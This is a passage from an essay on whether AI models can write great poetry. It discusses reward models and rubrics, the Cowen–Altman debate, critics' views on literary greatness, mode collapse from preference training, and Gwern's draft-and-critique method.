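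A narrower version of the objection, that Claude only helped answer a question Riemann had posed, is harder to rebut. These proofs don't meet Hassabis's test for AGI, which requires new hypotheses. But Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is considered creative, even though he didn't come up with the theorem.

### A seven and a ten

No program can check whether a poem is great, so developers have to use people's judgments. One method is to ask people which of two poems they prefer and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their answers. It gives each poem a score r, chosen so that

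P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The other common method is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score a piece of work. A rubric for poems might give points for fresh images, a consistent tone and avoiding clichés.

The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman how far such methods could go in the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Cowen guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model that could write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. But he saw a big gap between a Neruda poem that is a 7 out of 10 and one that is a 10. He expected AI to reach 8.8 within a few years and perhaps never to reach the 10. Altman replied, "I think we will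 reach the 10, and you won’t care." The blind tests of AI poetry used models too old to show whether Cowen was right about the median poem.

Cowen thought rubrics would become good enough to produce very good poems. But he worried that a poem that rates a 10 may have something that "stands outside the rubric", in which case more training on rubrics could even be counterproductive.

Literary history gives him some support. An American critic writing a rubric for poetry in 1850 would probably have rewarded metre and rhyme, but Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* (1855) has little of either. The critic could then have added free verse, but the new rubric would have described what Whitman had already done, not what the next great poet would do. Still, some poets who learned rules from their teachers later broke them to good effect. Training on a rubric does lasting harm only if it penalises every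 departure that might have led to something better.

Altman answered that OpenAI might not need a rubric for greatness. Even if nobody there can write a poem that rates a 10, he said, it might be enough that they can recognise one. This is a good reply to Cowen's remark that OpenAI doesn't have William Wordsworth on its staff, because plenty of critics who couldn't write a great poem can recognise one, just as many mathematicians can follow a proof they would never have found.

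But Altman's suggestion needs more than that. Someone has to recognise the poem soon enough, and people are often slow. Gerard Manley Hopkins died in 1889, and his friend Robert Bridges didn't publish a collection of his poems until 1918. If a model writes a 10 once in a million attempts, critics also have to read about a million poems to reward one. If they use a reward model instead, its mistakes can lead it to reward the wrong poems. A critic who can pick out the best human poems may also be less reliable when judging the output of a model trained on that critic's judgments.

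Cowen suggested that perhaps humanity only decides collectively what counts as a 10, through a somewhat mysterious process shaped by history. Altman replied that this process, whatever it is, could provide some sort of signal to an AI. It could, but a verdict that takes forty years would arrive too late to be used in a training run that lasts months. Developers could instead train a model on past verdicts, using centuries of anthologies and criticism. Such a model might become very good at judging what earlier readers came to admire, but Whitman's case shows why this may not be enough.

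### Who decides that a poem is great

The literary critic Henry Oliver describes the collective process in more detail in The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?*. He thinks we recognise excellence in three ways: strong poets honour earlier ones by borrowing and departing from them, critics and scholars compare works across wide reading, and ordinary readers, whom Samuel Johnson called the common reader, keep reading some books and forget others. Oliver argues that Altman's approach uses only critics and readers, and he doubts that many of the right critics work for AI companies.

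The poets' judgment is the hardest to collect, because poets show it in what they go on to write. Paying a hundred poets for an afternoon wouldn't reveal whether a poem will influence the next generation. But AI poems could also influence human poets. Professional Go players studied AlphaGo's games and adopted some of its moves, and Oliver himself wonders what human poets will learn from AI poets.

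His account can mean two things. If poets, critics and readers detect a greatness that is already there, a machine may have written a great poem that no one has noticed yet. If they create that greatness, no poem is great on the day its author finishes it, whether the author is Emily Dickinson or Claude. In that case, a machine's failure to produce an acknowledged great poem by 2026 is weak evidence of how well it writes.

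The literary scholar Hollis Robbins looks for greatness in the poem itself. She thinks a great poem is both particular and universal, meaning that it comes out of a specific life, moment and culture but also speaks to people who share none of these. Ben Jonson's elegy for his seven-year-old son is a good example, since it is about one boy and readers have recognised their own grief in it for four centuries. Language models can write about grief in general, but they have no particular loss of their own to write about, and Robbins thinks they don't yet have a culture to write from either.

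This fits what experts found in blind tests, where AI poems came closest to human ones on technique and fell furthest behind on signs of a particular person. But it may be too narrow as a definition. One of Robbins's readers asked whether all great poetry is really about specific people or moments, and William Blake's "The Tyger" doesn't seem to be. Particular details also don't have to come from the writer's own life. Novelists invent them all the time, and a model without a son could in principle invent one convincingly. Experiments could test whether today's models have the skill to do so.

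### Why the poems sound alike

Training on preferences may make language models worse at writing distinctively. Before this training, a model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. Afterwards, it tends to give similar answers, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse.

A common training method rewards a model for high scores but penalises it for drifting away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each output y is proportional to

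old probability × e^(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β allows more drift. Imagine that a model begins poems about loss in one of four ways, and that β is 0.25:

| Opening image | Probability before training | Score | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty house | 40% | 2.0 | 90% |
| A bare tree | 30% | 1.5 | 9% |
| A stopped clock | 20% | 1.0 | 0.8% |
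| A dentist's bill | 10% | 0.5 | 0.06% |

The half-point difference between the first two scores means people prefer the empty house to the bare tree only 62 per cent of the time. After training, the model uses the empty house ten times as often. It almost never uses the dentist's bill, although an unusual opening with a low average score might have led to the best poem.

Training with a proof checker can also reduce variety, but this does less damage than it does in poetry, where a poem that resembles thousands of others is a cliché. A proof is still valid if it resembles earlier ones.

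Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has experimented with AI poetry for years, complains that chatbots asked to invent a random character keep choosing from a handful of names, such as "Nova", and that their poems are full of hums, ghosts, echoes and whispers. He doesn't think models have this problem before preference training, when they can take on almost any personality. To get around it, he makes the models work more like a writer. He supplies an initial image, and the models brainstorm related images, look up details, write a draft, criticise it, choose among alternatives and revise. One resulting poem, about laboratory animals, left a reader close to tears.

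One reader being moved by the poem is weak evidence, and Gwern's own taste influenced the result. The method is still interesting because criticism partly makes up for the lack of a way to check a poem. It should help as long as a model is better at finding faults than at avoiding them in a first draft. That seems likely, since GPT-5 interpreted Holyoak's poetry much better than it wrote its own.

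Gwern thinks almost all of this could run automatically except the initial image, because he has found no prompt that reliably gets a good one from a model. He thinks models lack anything like daydreaming, or the way an idea develops while a person is busy with something else. Holyoak's sight of the sea grass was a lucky accident of this kind. Gwern has considered having a model invent a large group of fictional authors with detailed biographies, compare the group with census data to make sure it is varied, and let each author find a subject.

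Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was rather like Gwern's, since he supplied the combination of ideas that Claude started from. The model that solved the invariant subspace problem apparently did so without such a hint, but it had a precisely stated problem, which gives a mathematician some of what an initial image gives a poet.

### Making, judging and caring

Great poetry may be hard for AI for three reasons, only the first of which is a limit on what a model can do. First, a model may be unable to write it. Second, people may be unable to recognize that a model's poem is great, or may take too long to agree that it is. Third, they may agree that the poem is great and still not care for it because no person wrote it.

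When nobody can judge a kind of creative work, models can end up worse at producing it, because they can't easily learn without those judgments. But if critics spend thirty years arguing over an AI poem, the delay isn't evidence that the poem is bad.

Altman's remark that "you won't care" concerns only the third reason. He compares poetry with chess, where the best players know that computers are far better but still care mainly about beating the person across the board. Cowen promised that he would care. Oliver thinks the comparison is imperfect, because people value art for being beautiful, meaningful and strange as well as for its form. He expects we will find out by experiment whether people can appreciate a poem that has no human author.

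Mathematicians have a milder version of the same feeling. Quanta Magazine reports that thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which holds that credit for a result should go to people and never to an automated system. Someone who signed it could still use the Riemann hypothesis in their own work if an AI proved it. A reader who wants to know that another person has felt what a poem describes may have no use for an AI's poem, however good it is. Excluding the poem for that reason doesn't make it worse, just as barring a chess program from the world championship may be sensible but doesn't make its moves weaker.
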